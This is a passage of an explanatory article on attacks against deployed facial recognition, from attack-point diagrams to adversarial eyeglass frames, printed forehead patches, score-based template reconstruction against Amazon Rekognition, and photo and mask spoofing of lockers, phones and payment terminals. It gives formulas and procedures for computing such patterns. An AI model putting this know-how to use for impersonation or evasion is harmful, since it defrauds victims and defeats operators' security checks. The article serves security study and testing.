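# Attacks on Deployed Facial Recognition Systems and Why Many Were Not Anticipated

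## How a face recognition system works and where it can be attacked

Facial recognition is software that compares images of faces to establish who a person is. Phones and laptops use it in place of a password. Banks use it to open accounts for customers no employee has met, border gates use it to check travellers against their passports, and police forces use it to search crowds for people on a list. Related software, called facial age estimation, judges a person's age from their face without identifying them. People have tried to defeat the software in every one of these uses. Some were researchers testing whether it could be done. Others wanted to get money, cross a border under another name, or enter a website meant for adults.

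Face recognition software makes few mistakes on ordinary photographs. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports accuracy above 99.8% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, up from 97% in earlier years. The people in this widely used set of test photographs were not trying to fool a recognition system.

### One face, from camera to decision

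Suppose a woman holds up her phone to log in to her bank. The camera captures a picture, or a few frames of video, and a face detector finds the face and draws a box around it. Alignment software then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, turns and resizes the picture so that the eyes are always in the same place, and crops out the rest. Recognition depends heavily on these steps. If the detector misses a face, the recogniser never receives it. Alignment improves accuracy, and Kilany and Mahfouz cite the example of FaceNet, a well-known recognition model whose accuracy rose from 98.87% to 99.63% with alignment, eliminating about two thirds of its errors.

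The recognition model is a deep neural network that turns the cropped face into a template (also called an embedding or feature vector), which is a list of usually several hundred numbers. No single number measures a facial feature such as the width of the nose. Engineers train the network on a very large set of labelled photographs until photographs of the same person produce similar templates and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones.

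The matcher then compares the new template, *a*, with the one on file, *b*. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of template a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In a toy example with three numbers per template, face A is (1, 2, 2), face B is (2, 1, 2) and face C is (2, −2, 1), all of length 3. A and B score 8/9, or about 0.89, B and C score 4/9, or about 0.44, and A and C score 0.

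In the last step, the system compares the score with a threshold and declares the two templates to be the same person if the score is above it. At a threshold of 0.6, only A and B pass. At 0.4, B and C pass as well, and if they belong to different people, the system has made a false match. The application (the bank, the door, the border gate) receives the yes or no and acts on it.

The matcher compares templates, which are numbers computed from images of faces, rather than the faces themselves. To unlock a woman's phone by passing as her, a man therefore needs an image whose template scores above the threshold against hers, even if he would not look like her to her friends.

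### What the threshold trades

Two pictures of the same person never give exactly the same template, because pose, light, expression, age and obstructions all change the image. Scores for genuine pairs therefore vary, as do scores for pairs of strangers. Joshi, Mazumdar and Dey (2018), in *Security Vulnerabilities Against Fingerprint Biometric System*, draw the two sets of scores as overlapping bell-shaped curves, and scores for faces overlap in the same way. Wherever the operator sets the threshold, some strangers score above it and some genuine users score below it.

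The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts at a given threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. Joshi and colleagues contrast a high-security site, which sets the threshold high and tolerates rejecting its own staff, with a university attendance register, which sets it low. The choice is commercial as much as technical, because a customer who cannot log in will complain, while a false match may go unnoticed for months.

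Moving the threshold cannot lower the false acceptance and false rejection rates at the same time; that requires a better model or better pictures. *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies log-in technology, has lowered the permitted limits for both rates in the new version of its face verification test.

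### One comparison or fifty thousand

Enrolment adds a person's reference image or template to the system, and it must happen before any comparison. A phone enrols its owner at set-up. A passport office enrols a citizen when it accepts her photograph, perhaps nine years before a border gate reads it.

After enrolment, the system can be used for verification or identification. Verification is a one-to-one comparison that checks whether a person is who they claim to be. Identification is a one-to-many search that looks for a person's identity in a database. The two can have very different error rates, even with the same model and threshold.

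If a system has a false match rate *f* and its database holds *N* people, a search for someone who is not in the database returns *N* × *f* false candidates on average. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false candidate is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a stranger attempting verification has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing as a given customer. At the same threshold, a search of 50,000 people returns 5 false candidates on average, and about 99% of searches return at least one. Reducing that 99% to about 5% requires a false match rate of 1 in a million, and the stricter threshold will miss more of the people the search is meant to find.

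Average error rates also hide considerable variation between people. *Biometrics 101* (Bolle, Connell and colleagues, 2002), an IBM research report, describes a classification of users known as Doddington's zoo. Sheep are the majority, whom the system recognizes reliably. Goats are users it often wrongly rejects. Lambs are easy to imitate, and wolves are good at imitating others. An attacker who can choose his victim will look for a lamb, and his chance of success is then higher than the average false match rate suggests.

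A larger reason not to treat the false match rate as a measure of security is that it measures resistance only to "zero-effort" attackers, who present their own faces, as Adler (2007) points out in *Biometrics system security*. A printed photograph of the account holder may score as high as her real face, in which case no threshold can reject the photograph without also rejecting her.

### What the attacker wants and what he has

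Judging whether a system is secure requires knowing who might attack it. Security engineers describe this in a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker controls.

An attacker usually attempts either impersonation, which means being accepted as another particular person, or evasion, which means not being recognised as oneself. Impersonation is used to get past a lock, and evasion to avoid being matched to a watchlist. Papers also call evasion dodging or obfuscation. Machine-learning authors use "evasion" more broadly, for any attack on a finished model, as opposed to poisoning, where the attacker slips bad examples into the training data. Evasion is generally easier than impersonation. Bolle and colleagues note that make-up or a mask will readily make a person look different, while an impersonator has to hide his own features and also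 reproduce someone else's. A fourteen-year-old trying to pass an age check has a third aim, which is to look older without having to resemble anyone in particular.

An attacker's knowledge of the system matters most for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by calculation so that a model gives the wrong output, often by changes too small for a person to notice. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target model's internals and can compute which changes to the image will move the template where he wants it. In a black-box attack, he lacks this access, but he may compute the changes on another model and hope that they transfer to the target. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that the white-box setting is common outside the laboratory, because companies seldom release their models' parameters. That is a fair point about commercial systems, but secrecy alone is a weak defence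 because attacks computed on another model can transfer.

*Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a draft ISO/IEC standard circulated for a committee vote, sets out a scheme for rating attacks by difficulty. The rating depends on the attacker's time, expertise and equipment, knowledge of the product, access to the product and to the victim's biometric, and how closely the attacker is watched. Images of a victim's face are easy to get because people publish their own photographs. Roberts (2006), in *Biometric Attack Vectors and Defences*, already called acquiring images trivial in the age of the digital camera.

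### Eight points of attack

The standard diagram of where a biometric system can be attacked dates from 2001, when Ratha, Connell and Bolle published *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems*. They used fingerprints as their example, but the diagram's eight attack points apply to any biometric. Roberts reproduces the points with short labels. The table restates them for faces and gives their current names in the right-hand column.

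| Point | Place in the system | What the attacker does | Class of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor (the camera) | Shows it a false face | Presentation attack |
| 2 | Channel from sensor to feature extractor | Sends old or false images | Injection attack |
| 3 | Feature extractor (the recognition model) | Makes it produce a template of his choice | Software tampering |
| 4 | Channel from extractor to matcher | Substitutes another template | Injection of a template |
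| 5 | Matcher | Forces a high or low score | Software tampering |
| 6 | Stored templates | Adds, alters or deletes a record | Database tampering |
| 7 | Channel from database to matcher | Alters the reference template on its way | Tampering in transit |
| 8 | Final decision | Replaces the no with a yes, or the reverse | Override |

Half of the eight points are machines or stores of data, and half are the channels between them, a division that *Security in biometric systems* (2020) also makes. In practice, point 1 differs from the rest because it is the only one an attacker can use without getting inside the device, the network or the server. The attack there, called a presentation attack, consists of showing a false face, such as a photo, a screen or a mask, to a real camera. The attacker doesn't need to know how the rest of the system works, and encryption doesn't stop the attack because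 the false face enters through the camera, as real faces do.

An injection attack bypasses the system's camera by feeding false images or data into the system. ISO/IEC define it more narrowly, as replacing the captured sample before feature extraction, which is exactly point 2. In a conference session that Biometric Update reported in October 2026, Stephanie Schuckers of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte and Chris Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium Biometrics split point 2 further. On a phone, false images can enter in the camera feed, inside the app or device, or between the app and the remote service. Detecting a false camera feed is a different problem from detecting a false face, though Schuckers uses "liveness" for both.

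Some attacks are named for how the image was made, so they can enter the system at more than one point. Face-swap software, for example, puts one person's face on another's image or video, often in real time. Showing the result to a camera on a screen is a presentation attack, while sending it in place of the camera's signal is an injection attack. An attacker can likewise print an adversarial example and wear it at point 1, or submit it as a file at point 2.

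The morph is the attack that fits the map worst. A morph is an image blended from two faces so that both people match it, which works because its template can be close enough to both of theirs. Once the issuing office has accepted it, the morph is stored at point 6, where a tampered record would be, or in a passport's chip. But an official enrolled it in the ordinary way, without anyone breaking into a database, and the camera, model and matcher at the gate all work as intended.

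The eight points do not include enrolment. The IBM group added it the next year, when Bolle and colleagues listed eleven points, the new ones being enrolment, the channel from enrolment to the database, and the application behind the system. They also argue that enrolment must be more secure than everyday authentication and is best done under trusted, competent supervision. Roberts explains why in his account of false enrolment. If someone registers under a false identity, the system stores their real biometric under that identity and will keep confirming it.

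Later authors added more attack points to the list. Joshi and colleagues have sixteen, and a framework by Bartlow and Cukic, which Roberts describes, has twenty. Roberts complained, with some justification, that the models were growing too complicated for practitioners to use, but the longer lists include attacks that the short one leaves out. For example, Joshi and colleagues describe an administrator who lowers the threshold so that an accomplice can get through on a false match, which changes a setting but leaves the matcher and templates intact. They also describe coercion at gunpoint. When a user is coerced or takes a bribe, the face and the match are both genuine, so nothing in the image reveals the attack.

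Lists like these have been in print since 2001, so it is debatable which later attacks were unanticipated. Roberts wrote in 2006 that designers had often failed to consider the weaknesses that attackers later exploited, or had dismissed them as implausible. A diagram helps designers notice weaknesses they would otherwise miss, but it doesn't stop them from dismissing those weaknesses as implausible.

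### How laboratories test liveness detection

The matcher establishes whose face is in the image. Separate checks, called liveness detection, are meant to establish that a live person is in front of the camera. They may test for the texture of paper or the glare of a screen, or require the user to turn her head. An impostor with a photograph has to get past both the matcher and these checks.

Laboratories that test liveness detection report both the share of attacks that the check accepts as genuine (the attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER) and the share of genuine users that it rejects as attacks (the bona fide presentation classification error rate, or BPCER). Lowering one tends to raise the other, as with false matches and false rejections. In matching, a "false positive" usually means a stranger let in, but in ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023),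 the international standard for these tests, it means a genuine user whom the check has flagged as a fake.

The second rate behaves like an ordinary error rate. If a bank handles a million genuine log-ins a day and its check wrongly rejects 1% of them, ten thousand genuine log-ins fail each day. The first rate is much harder to interpret, as an example from ISO/IEC shows. A laboratory tries ten kinds of fake, a hundred times each, on two systems. The first system catches 90% of the attacks and the second 85%. But the first catches every attack of nine kinds and misses every attack of the tenth, while the second catches 85% of each kind. An attacker who learns about the tenth kind can get past the first system every time, so that system is less secure despite its better average. For this reason, laboratories following the standard analyse each kind of fake separately.

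Even separate rates do not generalize well. When researchers measure a false match rate on a large and representative group of people, they can expect roughly the same rate from another such group. There is no representative sample of fakes, because nobody can list all the materials and methods that people will think of. For fingerprints, ISO/IEC estimates that current materials alone would yield tens of thousands of kinds of fake, that a proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and that the results would still not apply to the next new material. A more skilful tester may also get a higher error rate from the same fake on the same device. So a certificate stating that a system stopped every attack in a test covers only those attacks, as carried out by that laboratory, and gives no error rate for attacks the laboratory did not try.

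### From a guard at the gate to a stranger's phone

The eight points of attack are the same as in 2001, but the people who can reach them have changed. Organisations used to own the camera, fix it to a wall and often post a guard beside it. Anyone who held a photograph up to it risked arrest and could not reach the cable behind it. The IBM researchers foresaw that this would change. *Secure User Authentication Using Automated Biometrics* (2001) warned that resistance to attack mattered even more in "unattended remote applications such as e-commerce", and a year later Bolle and colleagues added that a remote attacker might have time for many attempts before anyone noticed, or might physically interfere with the device at his end. For some years, caution about unsupervised use kept the problem small. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2016) still said that attacks through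 the sensor had limited the use of biometrics where no agent of the owner was watching. Then phones with good cameras spread, and banks and public services took up remote identity proofing, which means checking a new customer online by comparing an identity document with a selfie or video. The customer is now a stranger who controls the camera, the computer and the connection between them, chooses where to use them, and can try again later. ISO/IEC observe that an injection attack requires partial control of the device and that the device is therefore mostly unsupervised. A customer's own phone meets both conditions from the start. Enrolment, which the IBM group wanted under competent supervision, takes place on the same phone. Suppliers have not settled who is responsible for what, and Allgrove told the 2026 conference that some consider the data beyond their scope once their app has processed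 it.

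## Printed eyeglass frames and patches that fool the recogniser

An attacker can mislead a recogniser without controlling the phone or its connection. He wears something whose pattern he has computed against a recognition model, so that a real camera takes an accurate picture of him but the model misidentifies him. Researchers have tried this for a decade, mostly with eyeglass frames and patches stuck to the face. Because the wearer is a live person, he can also blink or turn his head when a liveness check requires it.

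The idea began with the adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014. Those were image files, so an attacker could set the value of every pixel. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues took on the harder case of a person in front of a camera, who controls only their own appearance. They also wanted a disguise that a guard would not notice, which ruled out masks and heavy make-up. Glasses suited both aims. Many people wear them, and a wearer whom the system failed to recognise could plausibly blame the software.

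### What printing does to a computed pattern

Sharif and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker and first let simulated attackers edit image files. When the attackers could alter the whole face, every attempt at evasion or impersonation succeeded, and the changes were almost invisible, averaging 1.7 units of colour value per pixel. The researchers then found that printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units per pixel, about thirteen times the size of the changes, so printing would have obscured them.

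Eyeglass frames suited the attack because they can be printed and their colours can vary widely without looking odd. The frames covered about 6.5% of the pixels in the face image. When added digitally to image files, they worked nearly as well as changes to the whole face. Evasion succeeded in every attempt against all three models in the study. Impersonation succeeded in 91.67% of attempts against a model trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities, and in every attempt against two smaller models.

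Wearing the frames introduces more variation. The head turns, the expression changes, the glasses slip down the nose and changes in lighting alter the colours. The camera also blurs sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels, and the printer cannot reproduce some colours. A pattern computed for one photograph may depend on details that the next photograph lacks, so the researchers needed a single pattern that worked across many pictures of the same wearer.

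### The calculation behind the frames

Let *x* be a photograph of the wearer and *r* the change to its pixels, which is zero everywhere outside the frames. To impersonate a person *t*, Sharif and colleagues looked for the *r* that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁ × TV(r) + κ₂ × NPS(r)

The sum Σ runs over a set of photographs of the wearer to account for changes in pose and expression. A pattern that works on only one photograph gets a poor total.

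The first term measures how far the model is from naming the target:

loss(x, t) = −log( e^(f_t(x)) / Σ_c e^(f_c(x)) )

Here f_c(x) is the model's score for person *c*, and the sum in the denominator covers everyone the model can recognise. The loss falls from about 4.6 to about 0.1 as the fraction rises from 0.01 to 0.9. For evasion, the attacker replaces *t* with his own identity and reverses the sign of this term, so the search moves the model's output away from the correct identity.

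TV stands for total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(r) = Σ √( (r_i,j − r_i+1,j)² + (r_i,j − r_i,j+1)² )

A pattern of smooth patches has a lower total variation than a speckled one. Smooth patterns look more natural, and cameras capture them more accurately.

NPS is the non-printability score. For each pixel, the researchers multiplied together its distances from each colour in a list of those their printer could produce. If the pixel is close to any of those colours, one factor is near zero and so is the product. The pattern's score is the sum of these products over all its pixels. The weights κ₁ and κ₂ set the importance of smoothness and printability relative to fooling the model.

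Access to the inside of the model makes the search practical, because the attacker can calculate whether making each pixel of the frames slightly lighter or darker would lower the total. The attacker then changes all the pixels a little and repeats. This is gradient descent, which engineers use to train neural networks, but here it adjusts the picture instead of the model. Sharif and colleagues also moved and tilted the frames slightly at random in each round, so that the pattern would still work if the glasses sat a little crooked. Computing one pattern took up to four and a half hours on a laptop of the time, and printing it cost about 22 US cents.

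### Three wearers

Three of the paper's four authors wore the frames in the physical tests. A model can only misidentify someone it has been trained to recognise, so the team trained two models that included the wearers, reusing most of the layers of the celebrity model. One model covered ten people and correctly identified 97.43% of ordinary held-back photographs, while the other covered 143 people and correctly identified 96.75%. The team randomly chose the people each wearer would try to impersonate.

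In the last column of the table, an impersonation counts only if the model's probability for the target also exceeded a threshold. Sharif and colleagues set the threshold at 0.85 for the smaller model and 0.90 for the larger, because at those values the models rejected nearly all zero-effort impostors and still accepted about 92% of genuine images.

| Model | Wearer | Evasion | Person to impersonate | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
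|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Third author, man, 41 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Second author, woman, 24 | 97.22% | The first author | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | First author, man, 24 | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third author | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second author | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
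| 143 people | First author | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

As expected, evasion was the easier task, except for the first author against the smaller model. In the standard frames he did not evade it in any photograph, and he reached an 80% success rate only with larger frames that filled 10% of the image. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate glasses with him, because he was the only person who wore them in its training photographs.

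The success of impersonation depended heavily on the pairing of attacker and target. A 41-year-old man passed as Milla Jovovich in most photographs, while two of the six pairings worked about one time in six. Sharif and colleagues note that this rate might be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts, but both pairings failed completely with the threshold in place.

The percentages are less exact than they look. Each is a share of 30 to 50 photographs of one person in one session, so the evidence on impersonation consists of six pairings of wearer and target. All the photographs show the wearer at a fixed distance, with a neutral expression, in a room without exterior windows. The researchers say these conditions are closer to those of a camera inside an office than one in a street. They did not test whether bystanders would notice the frames, and left that to later work with human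 subjects.

The models also differed from most current systems. They picked the most probable name from a fixed list, whereas the systems described earlier compare two templates. The 2016 experiment showed that a computed pattern could still affect a recognition model after being printed on an object and captured by a camera, but not how often this would work against a product.

The team also made a first attempt at attacking a system whose internals they could not see, the commercial recognition service Face++. They trained it to recognise the same ten people. For each picture, the service returned the three most likely names with a confidence score for each. The researchers tried many differently coloured frames, kept those that moved the scores towards the target, and varied them again. All four impersonations they attempted succeeded in each of three runs, after 25 to 134 queries on average.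 They used only image files, and nobody wore the frames.

Boing Boing (2016) said the glasses had fooled Alibaba's "smile to pay" system, but the paper reports no test on any payment system.

### Transfer to a model the attacker has not seen

Phones and door terminals do not usually return scores as Face++ did, so an attacker has to compute the pattern on another model, called a surrogate or proxy, and rely on it also fooling the target. This transfer is possible because models trained for the same task often respond to similar features of a face. It can fail if the pattern exploits a peculiarity of the surrogate that the target does not share.

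Much of the research since 2016 has tried to make patterns more robust or more likely to transfer. The same group's next paper, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), replaced the search for one pattern with a second neural network that generates frames, intended to make them more robust and less conspicuous. In *Accessorize in the Dark* (2023), Cohen and Sharif turned to the near-infrared cameras used to secure many doors, which people had supposed were safer because infrared images vary less than colour ones.

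*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to avoid recognition, traces the move from frames to larger stickers, face masks and three-dimensional shapes. Researchers moved on partly because frames leave little room for a pattern, and partly because flat accessories are less effective against commercial systems and anti-spoofing checks can detect them. The survey reports that three-dimensional shapes evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access control systems in physical tests. Even so, it lists transferring attacks to unknown commercial systems without querying them as a central challenge.

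Anti-spoofing software, another name for the liveness checks described earlier, can also obstruct these attacks because it may react to printed paper on a real face. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) observes that attacks which work well on a recognition model alone are less practical against a complete system, since the anti-spoofing model catches a substantial number of them. It proposes computing patterns against both models at once. A high success rate against a recogniser alone is therefore a poor guide to how well an attack would work at a bank or an airport.

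### Nineteen phones and a commercial service

In January 2021, RealAI, a Chinese company with roots in Tsinghua University's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, claimed to have fooled the face recognition on 19 Android phones. *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) reports that the company's testers used a photograph of the phone's owner to compute a pattern for the eye region, then wore the pattern on a pair of glasses. Of the 20 phones they tried, all 19 Android phones, from cheap models to a flagship released the month before, unlocked within 15 minutes, but the iPhone 11 did not. The team also reported passing the face checks of some government and financial apps, and opening a bank account online as the owner.

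If the account is accurate, a computed accessory worked on a wide range of phones whose makers had not disclosed their recognition models. But the account comes from the company itself, through a trade news site. Kang does not say how many people wore the accessory, how many attempts failed, or why the iPhone resisted it. He also mentions no control test with an ordinary printed photograph of the owner's eyes. Such a test matters because the pattern was made from the owner's photograph and covered the wearer's eye area. If a plain cut-out had unlocked the same phones, the weakness would have been a poor check for printed images, and the computed pattern would have added little.

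MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, carried out an exercise whose steps are better documented, but whose success rate is not given. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, a copy of the record in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how MITRE's red team (staff who play the attacker) used a valid account to access a commercial face identification service. They optimised a pattern on a proxy model and turned it into a physical patch. To keep the patch effective when captured by a camera, they computed the pattern over many simulated views. This technique, called expectation over transformation, extends the small random shifts that Sharif and colleagues had applied to their frames. The patch made the service return wrong identities that the team had chosen.

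The exercise dates from 2020 and is good evidence that attacks can transfer to a commercial service. But without the number of attempts or wearers, it is unclear whether the attack worked nearly every time or only once.

More recently, researchers have moved the pattern from paper to a screen. Printed patterns need careful colour calibration, but a phone display avoids much of this because its brightness and content can change on the spot. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) presents an evasion patch that a person shows to the camera on a smartphone, and reports tests on commercial interfaces and a real camera. If somebody is watching, a person holding a phone beside their face is easier to notice than one wearing glasses.

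### A patch on the forehead

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured transfer more fully in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*. Their patch, called GaP, is a grey rectangle of blurred spots worn on the forehead. It serves only for evasion, and they aimed for one pattern that would work for any wearer. They submitted pairs of images to the surrogate model, a well-known recogniser called ArcFace, and used only the similarity scores it returned. Starting from a blank patch, their program repeatedly proposed random spots and kept the one that most lowered the wearer's similarity to himself, using some 10,000 to 20,000 queries in all.

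Commercial services limit how fast a customer can send queries. Kaznacheev and colleagues quote limits of 20 queries a minute for one service's free tier and ten a second for its paid tier. At those rates, 10,000 queries would take more than eight hours on the free tier and about 17 minutes on the paid tier. Rate limits alone would therefore mainly delay a patient attacker.

On edited photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, the patch defeated ArcFace in 80.7% of pairs and FaceNet, which was not used to calculate the patch, in 86.4%. A plain grey rectangle defeated them in only 2.3% and 15.9%, so covering part of the forehead does not explain the result. However, a piece of a stranger's forehead pasted in the same place defeated ArcFace in only 5.7% of pairs but FaceNet in 68.2%. Much of the apparent transfer to FaceNet may therefore reflect how easily that model fails on partly altered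 faces. The ArcFace result is stronger evidence for the calculation because it involved no transfer.

Ten people then wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera for 60 seconds, indoors and outdoors, moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, depending on the light and the database, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. A watchlist system that used ArcFace and needed only one or a few good matches to raise an alert would still have had plenty of chances to do so, because a camera records many frames as a person walks past.

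The researchers call the patch visually conspicuous and expect that human observers would often detect it. A grey rectangle on the forehead lacks the advantage that made glasses attractive, which was that they would not draw attention. The researchers did not test commercial systems, and they consider the patch's effect on models with fundamentally different designs an open question. They describe the trials as indoor, although their results include outdoor daylight.

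### Impersonation at strict thresholds

Raising the threshold defeated the weaker impersonations of 2016, and operators still rely on it for sensitive uses. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) examined how well a higher threshold protects a service that reports similarity scores. They attacked Amazon Rekognition, which rates the likeness of two faces from 0 to 100. Its default threshold is 80, and Amazon recommends 99 for law enforcement.

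The attack uses no accessory and does not start from a photograph of the victim. It tries to work out the victim's template from the scores. The toy faces used earlier to explain cosine similarity show how this is possible. Suppose the victim's template is (2, 1, 2), which the attacker does not know. He submits three faces whose templates on his own model are (1, 2, 2), (2, −2, 1) and (2, 1, −2). These point at right angles to one another, and all have length 3. The service returns similarities of 8/9, 4/9 and 1/9. Multiplying each template by its score and adding the results gives

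8/9 × (1, 2, 2) + 4/9 × (2, −2, 1) + 1/9 × (2, 1, −2) = (2, 1, 2)

which is the victim's template. A second neural network, trained to run recognition backwards, then turns the template into a picture of a face.

Real templates have hundreds of numbers, and Kim and colleagues allowed themselves only 100 queries, so their reconstruction is an approximation. They traced the error to three causes: the attacker's model and the target do not arrange faces in exactly the same way, 100 scores leave part of the template undetermined, and the picture never matches the estimated template perfectly. An earlier attack with the same number of queries had all three problems and succeeded only 0.33% of the time at a threshold of 99 when Kim and colleagues repeated it. They corrected for the mismatch between the models, chose query faces that span the main ways faces differ, and built a better network to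 make the picture. Their attack succeeded 92.8% of the time at the same threshold on Labeled Faces in the Wild, and more than 95% of the time on two other sets of photographs.

Success rates ranged from 32.63% to 89.27% against three openly available models, at thresholds meant to give a false match rate of one in a million. The reconstructed faces often did not look like the victims to people, yet some received higher match scores than a second genuine photograph of the same person.

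The attack requires the attacker to compare faces of his choice with the enrolled face and see the scores. An app that reports only yes or no doesn't show him the scores. Kim and colleagues call hiding them the obvious remedy, though an employee with access to the raw responses could still collect them. Changing the recognition model may help more. When Kim and colleagues attacked a model trained with one published defence, their success rate fell to 0.13%.

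Second, someone has to get the finished picture into the system. The researchers submitted image files directly to Amazon's interface, using test photographs they had enrolled themselves. They did not print the faces or show them to a camera, and they faced no liveness check. They suggest that an attacker could combine their method with existing spoofing techniques but have not tested this.

### The search for a criminal case

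Neither these works nor MITRE's records document a crime in which the offender wore or displayed a computed pattern. MITRE's definition of *Physical Countermeasures* covers disguises, decoys, and patterns printed on stickers or T-shirts. PromptRiskDB lists the technique's maturity as "demonstrated", and the face recognition case it gives for the technique is MITRE's own exercise. Two of the eleven entries in *Case Studies Page*, an early list of MITRE's cases, are attacks on a face recogniser. One is the same exercise, and the other involved a hijacked camera.

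The word "adversarial" can be misleading. In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023) cited losses of over $77 million from an "adversarial attack" on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system. The losses came from the Shanghai tax invoice fraud, in which the offenders replaced the camera feed rather than computing a pattern to fool the model.

Some uses of these frames and patches may have gone unrecorded. MITRE's catalogue relies partly on cases that others submit, and a person who evades a watchlist leaves no match for anyone to investigate.

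## Photographs, masks and sleeping owners at phones, lockers and payment terminals

An attacker does not need a computed pattern if the system accepts an ordinary picture of the right person. In October 2019, fourth-graders from a science club in Jiaxing, eastern China, told a local television programme that printed photographs would open Hive Box parcel lockers. The company had lockers in over 100 Chinese cities and was testing a feature that let customers collect deliveries by showing their face. Sixth Tone's *Facial-Recognition Smart Lockers Hacked by Fourth-Graders* reports that the programme's host repeated the experiment and succeeded almost every time, failing only when he did not hold the photograph steady.

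Song (2019) explains in *Hive Box stings users with buggy machines* that the locker's camera formed a flat image, equivalent to a printed photograph. The pupils had used pictures of their parents, so the matcher correctly found a match, but the locker did not measure depth. It cannot have required the face to move either, since a steady photograph worked better than a shaky one.

The day after the broadcast, Hive Box said that the feature was still in beta testing and that the company had suspended it. In January 2019, China's State Administration for Market Regulation found that photographs could also open 15% of leading smart locks with facial recognition, Sixth Tone reports.

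### Telling a face from a copy

Liveness checks look for physical differences between a real face and a copy. *Biometric Authentication Under Threat*, a 2019 talk by Chen, Ma and Ma from a security laboratory at the Chinese technology company Tencent, lists the main methods: searching the image for traces of paper or a screen, asking the user to do something, and adding special hardware.

Texture analysis detects the traces left when a camera photographs a picture of a face. Colours shift, focus softens, and the dots of a print or the pixel grid of a screen may be visible. Engineers train a classifier on many real faces and many copies to detect these traces, sometimes from a single frame.

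Software can distinguish a flat photograph from a real face by how the picture changes when the phone moves. Suppose a phone is 30 cm from the tip of a woman's nose and 40 cm from her ears. When the phone moves slightly sideways, each point shifts across the picture by an amount inversely proportional to its distance, so her nose shifts a third further than her ears. In a photograph held parallel to the phone, nose and ears shift equally. Software can measure these shifts with optical flow, which calculates how far each part of the picture has moved between frames. A cruder motion test is to prompt the user to nod, blink or say a word. This stops a still photograph, but not a video of the right movement or someone who nods while wearing a mask.

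Depth can also be measured directly. A time-of-flight sensor emits light and times its return:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

If the tip of the nose is 2 cm closer to the sensor than the cheeks, light reflected from it returns about 0.13 billionths of a second sooner. Apple's Face ID instead projects a pattern of infrared dots and works out the shape of the face from how the pattern bends. A sheet of paper or a phone screen fails either test because it is flat. Infrared cameras also help detect flat copies because skin, ink and glass reflect infrared light differently, and a screen that shows a face in visible light shows little or nothing in infrared.

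Each method of detecting a fake face excludes only certain kinds of copy. A mask has depth and can move, so it can pass depth or motion checks that would reject a printed photograph. A sleeping owner can pass checks for a live person and a matching face without having agreed to unlock anything.

### Masks at the till and a phone screen at the airport

Two months after the locker story, the American company Kneron said its staff had fooled several systems in public places. The journalist Jeff John Roberts (2019) described the tests in *Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos*. They varied considerably in difficulty.

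| Where Kneron tried | What it showed the camera | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Alipay and WeChat payment terminals in shops in Asia | High-quality 3D mask | Purchases went through |
| Self-boarding terminal at Schiphol Airport, Amsterdam | Photograph on a phone screen | The sensor accepted it |
| Railway stations in China | Photograph on a phone screen | The team says it gained access |
| Apple's iPhone X | Not stated | The attempt failed |

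The phone-screen results are more worrying, because the same simple trick had opened the parcel lockers and more is at stake at a public transport gate. But tricking the sensor at Schiphol falls short of boarding an aircraft under another name, and Roberts does not report that anyone did that. He also does not say how many attempts were made. Schiphol, WeChat and Alipay did not respond to his questions.

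The payment terminals had better protection. According to Song, WeChat had said in October that its depth-sensing technology resisted videos, paper and masks in tests. If Kneron's account is right, a good enough mask defeated it. An attacker needs a mask of someone whose face is already registered with the payment system, and Kneron bought its masks from specialist makers in Japan. Kneron accepted that such fraud was unlikely to spread but thought rich or famous people might be targets.

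Kneron was developing its own facial recognition, designed to run on the device instead of in the cloud. Its chief executive said that rivals were taking shortcuts and that the technology to fix these problems already existed. The flaws Kneron reported may be real, but it had a commercial reason to publicise its successes, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them.

### A mask against depth sensing

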